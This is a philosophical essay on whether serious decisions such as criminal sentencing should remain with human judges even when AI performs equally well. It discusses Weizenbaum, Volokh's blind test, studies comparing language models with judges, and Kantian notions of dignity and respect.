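# Why some decisions may need a human: dignity, responsibility and solidarity

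## The question: tasks a machine could do and perhaps should not

Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have disagreed about whether some tasks should be left to humans even if a machine could do them equally well. Most of the disputed tasks involve making a serious decision about another person or caring for them, such as passing sentence, diagnosing an illness, firing a weapon or comforting the dying. Many people who want humans to keep these tasks hold that it matters who decides, and how, even if machines would do them well. They appeal to the dignity and moral judgment of rational beings, to responsibility, and to solidarity between the person who judges and the person being judged.

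In a hypothetical country, a human judge with twenty years on the bench presides over one court and a machine presides over another. Each sentences a man to eighteen months in prison for the same kind of fraud. The men have the same clean record and the same excuses, and the written reasons for their sentences match word for word. Both courts have sat for years, and appeal judges find mistakes equally often in both, equally serious and affecting the same sorts of people. The courts also cost the same and take the same time. What complaint could the man sentenced by the machine have?

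He cannot object to the length of his sentence, the written reasoning or the risk of a mistake without objecting on the first man's behalf too. Any remaining complaint must be about the judge or how the judge arrived at eighteen months. Some people would say he has no complaint, because a way of deciding is only as good or bad as its results. Others believe the first man received something that the second did not, and they must then explain to him what it was.

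### Weizenbaum's question

The general question predates any machine that could plausibly serve as a judge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked it in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought the primary question was "whether there are objectives that are not properly assignable to machines", and that it was sterile to keep predicting what computers would or would not manage to do. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) has since returned to that line in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

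Weizenbaum came to the question through his own program, ELIZA, which held typed conversations in English. He described it in print in 1966. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that the program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords, then used the rules attached to the highest-ranked keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" outranked "I", for example, because people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program would ask who. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because ELIZA had no knowledge of the world, and a therapist of that kind can pose as having almost none.

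According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret in conversation, not as a chatbot. Users confided in the program, and according to one anecdote, his secretary asked him for privacy while she did so. Writers in medical journals hailed ELIZA as a breakthrough and looked forward to clinics treating hundreds of patients at once. Weizenbaum was stunned that professionals, and not only users, read so much into a simple program that they were ready to hand over a substantial part of their work to it. He wondered what they could think that work was.

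Weizenbaum's answer in the book covers judges as well as psychiatrists. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage at length. Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may in some cases reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so they ought not to make them. This is nearly the same as the second man's complaint. Weizenbaum then added a weaker argument, that since we do not now have any way of making computers wise, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer hold if somebody built a wise computer, whereas an objection to the basis of a decision may stand however good the decisions become.

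A similar mixture appears in his quarrel with John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist, who had reviewed the book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had ever set a limit on how intelligent computers might become, and agreed that one main point of the book was that computers should not do some tasks. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects and spread an image of human beings that would badly damage human culture, and he did not see how such a treatment could be a cure in any full sense.

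These worries are serious, but they concern how the treatment affects people. If a study followed a therapy program's patients for several years and found that they thought no worse of themselves than patients of human therapists, that would weaken the objection. The objection also hardly applies to the man in the second court, unless a machine's sentence harms him in some way that the same sentence from a human judge would not.

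### What people prefer and what they think right

In 2025 the economist Daniel Susskind asked what paid work would remain for humans if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. Part of his answer was that people may value how a task is done as well as the result. He distinguished between those who simply prefer that a human do the task and those who believe a human ought to.

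Chess is his clearest example of a preference. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a human partner probably adds nothing to a good chess program. The game has still flourished, because people like to watch other people play it. If they came to prefer watching programs, they would wrong nobody. The belief that a human judge should take part in serious sentencing decisions is more than a preference. People who hold it think that something would be wrong in a country that sentenced people by machine, and they would presumably still think so if most of its citizens had stopped minding.

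Susskind admits that the line can be unclear in practice, as recent remarks by lawyers show. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave a lecture in April 2026 on experiments that compare AI models with human judges. In a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", as UChicago News reported in *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?*. Posner is expressing a wish, but he also hints at a reason that others might share, which is that it makes sense to argue with a human judge. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, was more categorical. He said in an article, covered by Scottish Legal News in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, that AI should never displace the fundamentally human role of judging. This is plainly a claim about what ought to happen, but such a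 claim could still rest on a belief that machines would judge badly.

Susskind names three possible sources for an "ought" that does not rest on such a belief. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, hold that human beings, as rational creatures, have a capacity for moral judgment that a machine could imitate but not replicate. On this view, the second court produces what looks like a judgment, although nobody in it has judged. Others say that only a human being can be responsible for a decision, so only the first man has a judge who must answer for his sentence. The third source is solidarity, an idea Susskind takes from Tasioulas, who thinks that when one human being judges another, they share a bond because both have a rational nature and the chance to exercise it.

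Susskind does not claim that the list is complete. He rejects one candidate, explainability, which Tasioulas includes in his own account beside answerability and solidarity. We want a judge to give a decision whose rationale we can grasp, and machine learning often fails to supply one. But Susskind doubts that this will always favour the human. He observes that a doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis is likely to fall back on instinct and experience once her textbook knowledge runs out. A machine might one day explain itself better than she can, and anyone who cared only about intelligible explanations would then have to prefer the machine.

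### Reasons about results and reasons about process

The argument over explainability depends on the difference between two kinds of reason for or against a way of deciding. An *outcome reason* is based on the results of deciding that way, while a *process reason* is based on how someone decides or who decides, whatever the result.

"Results" here includes the sentence, the text of the reasons, the rate and spread of mistakes, the cost, the delay, and the effects on those involved. Suppose the second man feels insulted when he learns that a machine has sentenced him. His distress is an effect, so it is an outcome reason against machine judges, and it would disappear if he never found out or had grown up with such courts. If he is right to feel insulted, however, something in the process was insulting before he reacted to it, and that would be a process reason. Much of Weizenbaum's reply to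 McCarthy concerns outcome reasons like the man's distress, while his remark about unacceptable bases gives a process reason.

A reason of either kind may or may not be decisive. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* (Latin for "to that extent") when it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. If a machine could hear a case next week and the human judge could not hear it until the year after next, the delay counts against the human judge, even if a good process reason counts in her favour. So the second man might have a genuine complaint even if the legal system was right, all things considered, to send him to the machine. Susskind suspects that a moral limit on automation will last only if it does not depend on outcomes.

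In a real court, reasons about results and reasons about process arise together. To separate them, philosophers often assume that the machine decides at least as well as the human, which can be called the *equal-performance assumption*. Any remaining objection must then be about process. Philosophers can make this assumption without believing that any given machine meets it.

Another reason to separate what a machine could do from what it should do is that most of the familiar complaints about AI in court are about performance, and performance changes. In October 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took a case about teaching in Mississippi's public schools away from a judge whose office had issued an order drafted with generative AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, misquoted the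 legislation and relied on declarations from fictitious people. Such an order is unacceptable, but the objection to its fabrications would not apply to a tool that fabricated nothing. Concern about error can even be a reason to prefer AI. In one of Posner's experiments, human judges deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistake. Anyone concerned only about mistakes would have had to choose the models, though Posner was not sure that this was a virtue in a judge, since law students also apply rules rigidly.

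Bias may also be correctable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study from Duke University's law school, put twenty-five questions about whether some conduct was legally "reasonable" to twenty-six language models and to human participants. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, but they were more uniform and leaned further towards the government and corporations. That lean ought to worry anyone the government is prosecuting, but because researchers can measure it, developers can try to correct it. If they succeeded, this particular worry would be gone.

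Opacity is less simple, because the word covers two complaints. The first is that a defendant may not understand a decision well enough to challenge it, which clearer explanations would fix. The second is that an explanation may be clear but have little to do with what produced the decision, and better wording would not fix that. Posner raised this second complaint about language models, whose stated reasons may not be what drives their answers, and he allowed that human judges, too, often justify a decision in one way and reach it in another. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges on similar grounds. He grants that a system might accurately predict how a good human judge would decide a case, but objects that its prediction would still come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection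 is about the process, so it still applies under the equal-performance assumption.

The assumption needs a standard of performance, and research on bail shows how people can set it too low. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, reports that a model trained only to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, apparently because the judges gave too much weight to whatever was most salient in a case. Tasioulas objects that such comparisons change the task to suit the tool. A judge deciding on bail has to consider the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants, as well as the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. This seems right, so the machine in the second court must match the human judge on everything that sentencing properly involves, not only on the part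 that is easiest to measure.

Such a machine is less far-fetched than it was. By late 2026 AI had helped to settle a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). She also reports that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, estimated that models from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In law, the American Arbitration Association has developed a platform on which AI helps to resolve disputes, and Posner finds that opinions written by AI can be hard to tell from those written by people. Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court said that Anthropic's model Claude had done an "exceptional job" on a difficult constitutional question, according to Lawfare, which also warned of confident and consequential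 errors.

Older assessments of AI's abilities reflect when they were made. Before ChatGPT, Tasioulas's article *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* placed machines with a broad range of human intellectual abilities "at best in the very remote future". In his 2023 lecture, he thought AI was nowhere near writing judgments that would persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as a human judge's do. His argument did not depend on either assessment, because in the same lecture he conceded that objections based on present flaws may look short-termist, and asked what would remain if engineers fixed them.

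Few people outside philosophy have to say whether a person should keep a task that a machine could do well. American judges and court staff have begun trying AI on debt collection cases and some of the more tedious parts of their work, and they tell Law360, in *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, that it is no replacement for human judgment. They may mean that the tools are not yet good enough, or that a person ought to decide however good the tools become. As long as the tools make mistakes, judges don't have to choose between these two reasons.

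## Whether it matters how a decision is made when the result is the same

Some lawyers would accept a program as a judge if it were good enough. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that we should in principle do so if its rulings are as good as a human judge's, however it reaches them. On this *results-only view*, only outcome reasons count, so the man sentenced by the machine has no more grounds for complaint than the other man. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about fairness and mercy, but they look for them only in the rulings.

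The view has a practical attraction, because a machine that ruled as well as a judge, at a fraction of the cost, could decide cases that are still waiting. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil before criticising the view.

### A blind test for judges

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, named his test after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. In the test, a computer program and about ten average human performers do the same ten or so tasks. If nobody can score the work objectively, a panel of experts grades it without knowing which competitor is the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, a standard Volokh calls the Ordinary Schlub Criterion. John Henry's victory did not help the railway,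 which could not hire a whole team of workers like him, and a court system likewise cannot hire only exceptional judges. The standard would be higher for a seat on the Supreme Court, because the average candidate is already a respected appellate judge.

When the competitors are judges, they write opinions, and Volokh wants a panel, perhaps of retired judges, to grade the opinions by how persuasive they are. Lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct, and a single lawyer may find several answers defensible, but each panelist can say whether an opinion convinced her. Being convinced means believing that the result is right, not just admiring the opinion's craft. Volokh asks how a panelist could call a program bad at judging if it keeps persuading her that its rulings are correct.

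He also thinks an AI judge would not be much harder to build than an AI advocate. A program that could write winning briefs could write the best opinion for each possible result, estimate which was most persuasive, and issue that one. Fact-finding needs a different test, in which human and machine competitors watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

Volokh cares little about how a machine judge reaches its decisions, and illustrates this with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and applies them. Judge Robby might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them against the binding precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby, even though Robby does not follow rules in any ordinary sense.

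Tasioulas describes the difference as one between complying with a rule and conforming to it. A judge *complies* with a rule if she takes it into account and it guides her decision. A decision *conforms* to the rule if it is the one the rule requires, however the judge reached it. For example, a driver who keeps to seventy because that is the limit complies with it, while one whose old van cannot go any faster merely conforms. Volokh asks only that judges' decisions conform to the rules.

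He treats a judge's other virtues in the same way. The oath of office and the sense of personal responsibility are valuable, he says, as means to sound and fair results. A machine may be incapable of compassion, but litigants need compassionate judgments, and the panel can grade for those too. One doesn't have to be a utilitarian about the law to accept the test, since a panel of Kantians could use it to find the judge whose rulings best respect people's rights.

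Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the law, recommends a similar approach that he calls "outcome-thinking". He wants us to ask what benefits judges bring, and whether machines could deliver them in different ways, such as by using processing power and vast amounts of data. He calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine can do a person's work only by copying how the person does it.

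Objections about performance do not count against this position. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills needed to find facts, the legal skills needed to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. If so, AI would fail Volokh's tests and he would not appoint it.

### Noise

The human average a machine has to match may be low. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, distinguishes *bias*, which is systematic error in one direction, from *noise*, which is unwanted variation. In *Noise*, a 2021 book with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, he described three forms of noise. One judge may decide differently after her football team loses, some judges are harsher than others overall, and some are harsh with one group and lenient with another.

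In their most striking example, a study of American asylum applications allocated to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Random allocation makes it unlikely that the second judge simply had more deserving applicants. Sunstein points out that an algorithm would give an applicant the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday, whether the previous five applications had succeeded or failed. He and his co-authors think that noise sometimes violates people's rights.

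Research on bail suggests that judges differ in more than how strict they are. According to *Man and machine*, the extra defendants whom strict judges jail come from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges merely had a lower tolerance for risk, those extra defendants would be the riskiest of the ones whom lenient judges release. So a defendant who draws a strict judge may go to jail although he is less dangerous than others whom the same judge releases.

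Sunstein accepts that a consistent system can be consistently wrong. *Man and machine* describes a comparison between judges deciding alone and the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool. The tool wrongly marked more people as likely to reoffend than the judges did, and it would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary.

It is also unclear how far Sunstein's argument applies to language models, which can vary in ways that a fixed scoring formula does not. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) supports him, since people in its experiments disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the researchers varied the model family, settings and prompt. But Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* found large differences between models. It analyses 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along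 and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. If neighbouring courts bought different models, litigants would face a lottery much like the asylum applicants'. A government could avoid that by buying one model for every court, but then one model's view of contracts would apply to everyone.

Using a model may also replace one bias with another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less swayed by prestige than people are, but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The results also varied between models and between runs.

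A supporter of the results-only view can accept all of this. It affects which judge to appoint, and Volokh would decide that by testing the candidates.

### Language models beside human judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on the judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers had created four versions of the case by varying whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

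A judge who simply followed the law would respond to the precedent and ignore sympathy. GPT-4o did this, as did law students in the original experiment, but the federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, and failed.

"Silicon Formalism", a later study by the same researchers, used a domestic case in which a passenger is hurt in a road accident while a friend is giving him a lift. Lawtee describes the study in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a rule, which settles the answer in advance, or a standard such as "reasonable care", which leaves more to the judge. They compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, and GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time.

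Posner and Saran use "correct" in a narrow sense, counting any departure from the law as an error. But they acknowledge that when the law is a standard, a judge who seems to depart from it may be using the discretion it gives her. According to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, a Washington Post columnist wrote that the first experiment revealed either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran suspect that whether the model was the better judge depends less on progress in AI than on old questions about the nature of law.

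This creates a difficulty for the results-only view, because nobody can choose a judge by results without knowing which results are good. Volokh lets the panel decide that. But if the retired judges on it are as open to sympathy as the serving judges were, they may find the strict machine's opinions less persuasive, and developers hoping to pass the test would have to build a machine that sympathy could sway. A panel of strict formalists would instead reward a machine that ignored sympathy. Volokh could fairly reply that we already choose human judges without an agreed measure of good judging, and that trusted evaluators are the best we can do.

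AI models need not be rigid, either. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark from October, classifies each ruling as closest to a sound answer, a rigid application of the rules or a use of discretion without proper grounds. GPT-5.6's rulings were closest to the sound answer in 93.75% of cases, the rigid one in 5.47% and the ungrounded one in 0.78%. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller and weaker model with open weights, the figures were 34.38%, 20.31% and 45.31%, so it erred towards loose discretion more often than towards rigidity.

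*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to Volokh's blind panel. Sixteen contracts professors from fourteen American law schools wrote questions like those students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose forty. The professors and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

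On average, the AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers more often than not. They marked 3.53% of the AI answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. Longer answers tended to win, but Salinas and colleagues found that length, structure, tone and similar features explained only part of the AI answers' advantage. The AI answers did about as well on hypothetical cases, which require weighing arguments, as on recall questions.

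Judgments are much harder to write than short answers for first-year students, and some can send people to prison. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers gave language models the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice paper, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. Models have improved a good deal since then.

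### Choosing one's own partner

Volokh's panel sees only the opinions, which protects the machine from prejudice. But the panel therefore cannot consider anything valuable in how a judge reached her decision unless it shows in the text. If the human judge gave the first man something besides a sound ruling, a machine could pass the test every year without giving it to the second man.

Tasioulas thinks we often have reasons of this kind. We have *first-order* reasons to achieve certain outcomes, he says, and *second-order* reasons to achieve them in some ways rather than others. His example is choosing a life partner. A woman has a first-order reason to choose well. She also has a second-order reason to make the choice herself rather than leave it to a kindly parent or a benevolent government data analyst, even if she reasonably believes they are better judges. Tasioulas leaves open how she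 should balance the two reasons when they conflict.

The example is effective because the results-only view is that process has no value of its own. This is stronger than saying that good results usually outweigh a good process, and a single case in which process does have value of its own would refute it. Tasioulas spends little time on the view, which he calls "obviously incorrect".

Still, the example is less relevant to the man in the second court than it may seem. The woman has a special claim to choose her partner because it is her life, but a defendant does not choose his own sentence in either court. A closer example would be one in which it matters how someone else decides about a person.

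Suppose the judge in the first court took a bribe from an enemy of the defendant to impose eighteen months, and imposed the sentence without opening the file. An honest judge would have imposed the same sentence, and the clerk wrote the reasons an honest judge would have given. The bribed judge retires the next day and nobody finds out. Most of us would still say that she wronged the defendant, although an honest trial would have left him no better off. She did not comply with the law, even though her decision conformed to it, because she chose the sentence for the money.

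This case concerns a decision about someone else, but it hardly favours human judges. A bribe is of no use to a machine, and Volokh notes that one side might have no way to approach an AI judge privately. Some reasons for caring how a decision is made may therefore favour the machine. A reason that favours the human judge has to identify something that even an incorruptible machine would lack. Tasioulas proposes explainability, answerability and reciprocity, the last meaning that the judge and the person judged recognise each other as rational agents. But he does not think these alone show that AI could never properly replace a judge.

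### Hidden results and old habits

A defender of the results-only view can explain such examples away by saying that the supposed reason to care about the process is really a reason to care about the outcome, or that it is only a habit of mind.

People who choose their own partners may know their own tastes better and try harder to make the relationship work, and they have nobody else to resent if it fails. These advantages all concern results, and we can set them aside by supposing that the analyst chooses better and that the couple meet and fall in love without ever learning that he arranged it. They are as happy as any couple who met by chance. If the woman has still lost something, it must be something other than happiness or the quality of the match.

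The defender could reply that having chosen for herself is itself a good result. But if "she chose him herself" can count as a result, so can "a human being judged him", and then the second man's complaint is about results after all. Volokh's conclusion would no longer follow, because two courts that issued identical rulings could still differ in their results. The results-only view has consequences for AI judges only if "results" excludes who decided and how, and the partner and the bribed judge are difficult cases for that narrower version of the view.

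The argument from noise is also a little awkward for the view that only the result matters. Suppose an asylum seeker with a weak claim is randomly assigned to a judge who admits 5% of applicants, and she correctly refuses him. If he has no ground for complaint, then noise is bad only because it produces wrong decisions, and Sunstein's argument is really about error. But many people would say the system still treated him badly, because chance determined how seriously a judge would take his claim. Anyone who calls noise a violation of rights even when the decision is correct has accepted that how we decide can matter in itself.

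The second explanation is harder to dismiss. We learned to condemn bribery in a world where bribed judges usually give bad rulings, and our disapproval may carry over to the rare case where the ruling is right. Rules against bribery also work better if people do not stop to ask whether a particular bribe did any harm. Someone who thinks only results matter can therefore approve of our reaction and still deny that it reveals a value separate from results. More examples will not refute this view, since the same habit could be shaping our reactions to all of them.

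But explanations like this are too easy to come by. Our concern for the suffering of strangers also has a history, probably connected with living in small groups, and few people conclude that strangers do not matter. When a reaction might be a habit, we can ask what reason lies behind it. In the bribery case there is a good one: the judge owed the defendant her attention to his case and sold it. If the man in the second court can say only that judges ought to be human, he may well be voicing a habit. He needs to name something that the first man's judge owed him and gave him, and that no machine could give. The appeals to dignity, responsibility and solidarity are attempts to do this.

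It seems to me too strong, then, to say that process never matters, though little follows from this about human judges in particular.

### What people object to

In nine studies published in 2018 as *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked the idea of machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. It weakened somewhat if the machine only gave advice or seemed more expert, but it was hard to eliminate.

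A few years later, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans how fair they found proceedings before human and AI judges. People thought the human judges were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret, and in some circumstances it disappeared. The gap also seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough people believed the judge was than on doubts that an AI judge could understand a litigant's perspective. Much of the apparent objection to process was therefore doubt about performance. Both studies predate current AI models, and people's beliefs about accuracy may have changed.

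Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School separated the two kinds of objection more directly in 2025. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their survey of 2,357 American adults, covering 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation in their sample first for AI as it was at the time, and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, ten occupations per person. Friis and Riley also measured how far people thought using AI in a job was inherently wrong, whatever its benefits.

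People supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI, and 58% when they imagined an AI that was better and cheaper. Their resistance did not weaken at all for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says these jobs share caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership.

This is a harder test than assuming equal performance, because the imagined machine is better than the human. If people still object, their objection is unlikely to be about price or ordinary competence. But people do not always accept what a survey asks them to imagine. Someone who thinks a good therapist must have known grief may not believe the survey's premise that a machine outperforms human therapists. Her answer would then look like an objection in principle, although she doubts the machine's performance.

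Criminal offenders have a great deal at stake in a judge's decision, yet the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with them, reports that they prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks there is some wisdom in the offenders' attitude, because they want to feel respected by someone who can take responsibility for the decision. He may be right, but as Daniel Susskind's example of chess showed, people can prefer a human without believing that there ought to be one. Offenders might also hope that a human judge would be easier to sway.

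We can't tell from these findings whether the objectors are right. Even strongly felt attitudes may change quickly, as Volokh illustrates with polls on in vitro fertilisation. In 1969, 26% of Americans approved of it and 62% disapproved. By 1978, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. Perhaps people had disapproved only because IVF was new, and disapproval of AI judges may fade in the same way. But the polls alone don't show that people were right to change their minds about IVF, and a later poll in favour of AI judges wouldn't show that the second man had nothing to complain about. To know that, we would have to look at people's reasons.

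The surveys are more useful to people who run courts. They suggest that many people who now object would accept better machines, and they help predict how much resistance would remain. Volokh concedes that public refusal to accept a kind of judge may be reason enough not to appoint it, even if the refusal is irrational. Like the second man's distress, this is a reason about outcomes, because a court that people do not accept will have trouble settling their disputes.

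## Dignity: what is owed to the person a decision is about

The man whom the machine sentenced has to name something that a court owed him and that no machine could have given him. One answer is that the court owed him respect as a person, which a machine cannot show, however good its rulings are. People who hold this view often say that being sentenced by a machine violated his dignity. But "dignity" has several meanings, and under some of them he would have no complaint.

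### Price and dignity

Philosophers most often use "dignity" in a sense that comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1785. Kant thought that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a missing umbrella can be replaced by another umbrella or twenty pounds. Something with *dignity* is above all price and has no equivalent. A person has dignity in this sense even if nobody loves them or has any use for them.

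Kant sets persons apart from the things we want, which he thinks have worth only because we want them. Rational beings can set ends for themselves, and he calls them ends in themselves. This leads him to a rule known as the *formula of humanity*: treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the rational capacity to choose and pursue ends, not the human species. He later traces the dignity of rational beings to autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law.

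The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another, mostly without doing wrong. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver has agreed to this for his own purposes. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because the deception works only if the lender does not know that purpose.

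In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader thinks it somewhat misleading to call dignity a value and prefers to speak of the status of humanity. We usually try to get more of what we value, and we trade some of one good for more of another. A status instead limits what others may do to the person who has it.

Dignity is different from welfare. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to keep her patient cheerful may do him good, but she decides something for him that he could have decided himself. A prison sentence makes a man worse off but doesn't necessarily violate his dignity. Kant accepted punishment, and one of his objections to the Golden Rule was that a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. But Ulgen (2017) points out in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that Kant also thought wrongdoers keep their dignity and that nobody may hold them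 in contempt.

Dignity in Kant's sense also differs from rank. According to Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, the Romans used *dignitas* to distinguish people of high standing from the common people. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks modern societies have tried to extend the nobleman's rank to everyone. If the country with two courts sent rich defendants to the human judge and poor ones to the machine, the second man could complain that he was being given a lower rank. He could not make that complaint if a lottery assigned the cases or if everyone went before the machine.

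Feeling humiliated is different from suffering an offence against one's dignity. Sharkey discusses a puzzle about concentration camps. We say that the guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, yet nobody can take away a person's worth. The puzzle disappears if we separate the worth that every person keeps from the self-respect and standing that cruelty can destroy. Someone can suffer an offence against his dignity without feeling anything, as the deceived lender does until the debt falls due. He can also feel humiliated when nobody has wronged him. Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, thinks the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol raises no serious question about human dignity, though some people might see an indignity in it.

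### Recognition respect

The formula of humanity does not settle the second man's case by itself. The machine did not deceive him, and the country imprisoned both men for the same purposes. If imprisoning one man for those purposes treated him merely as a means, so did imprisoning the other. Anyone who thinks the machine wronged the second man has to consider how the court regarded him as well as what it did to him.

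The philosopher Stephen Darwall supplied the usual vocabulary in his 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect*. *Appraisal respect* is a good opinion of someone's character or work, and people can earn more or less of it. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give something its proper weight when deciding what to do. We owe it to all persons equally, just because they are persons, so a judge owes it even to a swindler she has a very low opinion of.

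With this notion, the argument against machine judges runs as follows:

1. A grave decision about a person ought to show that person recognition respect.
2. A decision shows such respect only if whoever makes it grasps what is at stake for that person.
3. A machine does not grasp what is at stake for anyone.
4. So when a machine makes a grave decision about a person, the decision does not show the respect that it ought to.

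The conclusion follows from the premises. None of them concerns the quality of the ruling, so the argument gives a process reason. The first premise limits the argument to serious matters such as prison, surgery or the custody of a child. It excludes minor decisions, such as whether a ticket barrier opens, in which few people want to be recognised as moral equals.

The second premise is easier to doubt. Darwall defines recognition respect by the weight a person gets in deliberation, and a machine might give the man's circumstances the same weight a good judge would. In *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons*, Kriegel and Timmons distinguish the role an emotion plays in our mental life from what it is like to have it, and they observe that philosophers have discussed respect almost entirely in terms of its role. If only that role matters, a machine could in principle show respect,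 but if respect must also be felt, a machine would need feelings to show it.

Institutions make the premise even harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) says that whoever shows respect is typically a conscious rational being, but that laws and institutions can express respect too. A ban on torture expresses respect for persons, even though a law cannot understand anything. The people who built the second court could say that it also expresses respect, because they gave every defendant a hearing, written reasons and an appeal.

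One possible answer to them starts from the encyclopedia's remark that respect is a form of attention, and that the word comes from the Latin for looking back or looking again. Legislators who ban torture attend to people in general, because they cannot know whom the ban will protect. But a criminal sentence is imposed on a particular person, so by this reasoning somebody should pay attention to that person before it is decided.

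### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka developed this answer in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), which is mainly about judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular people. She thinks that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save a patient, a human being must appreciate what the decision means for that person's life, endorse the decision and communicate it. She calls this *bearing the moral weight*. A judge who only reports a system's conclusion does not bear it. The requirement applies even if every expert agrees with the machine's conclusion, so it is separate from the worry that nobody will answer for the machine's mistakes.

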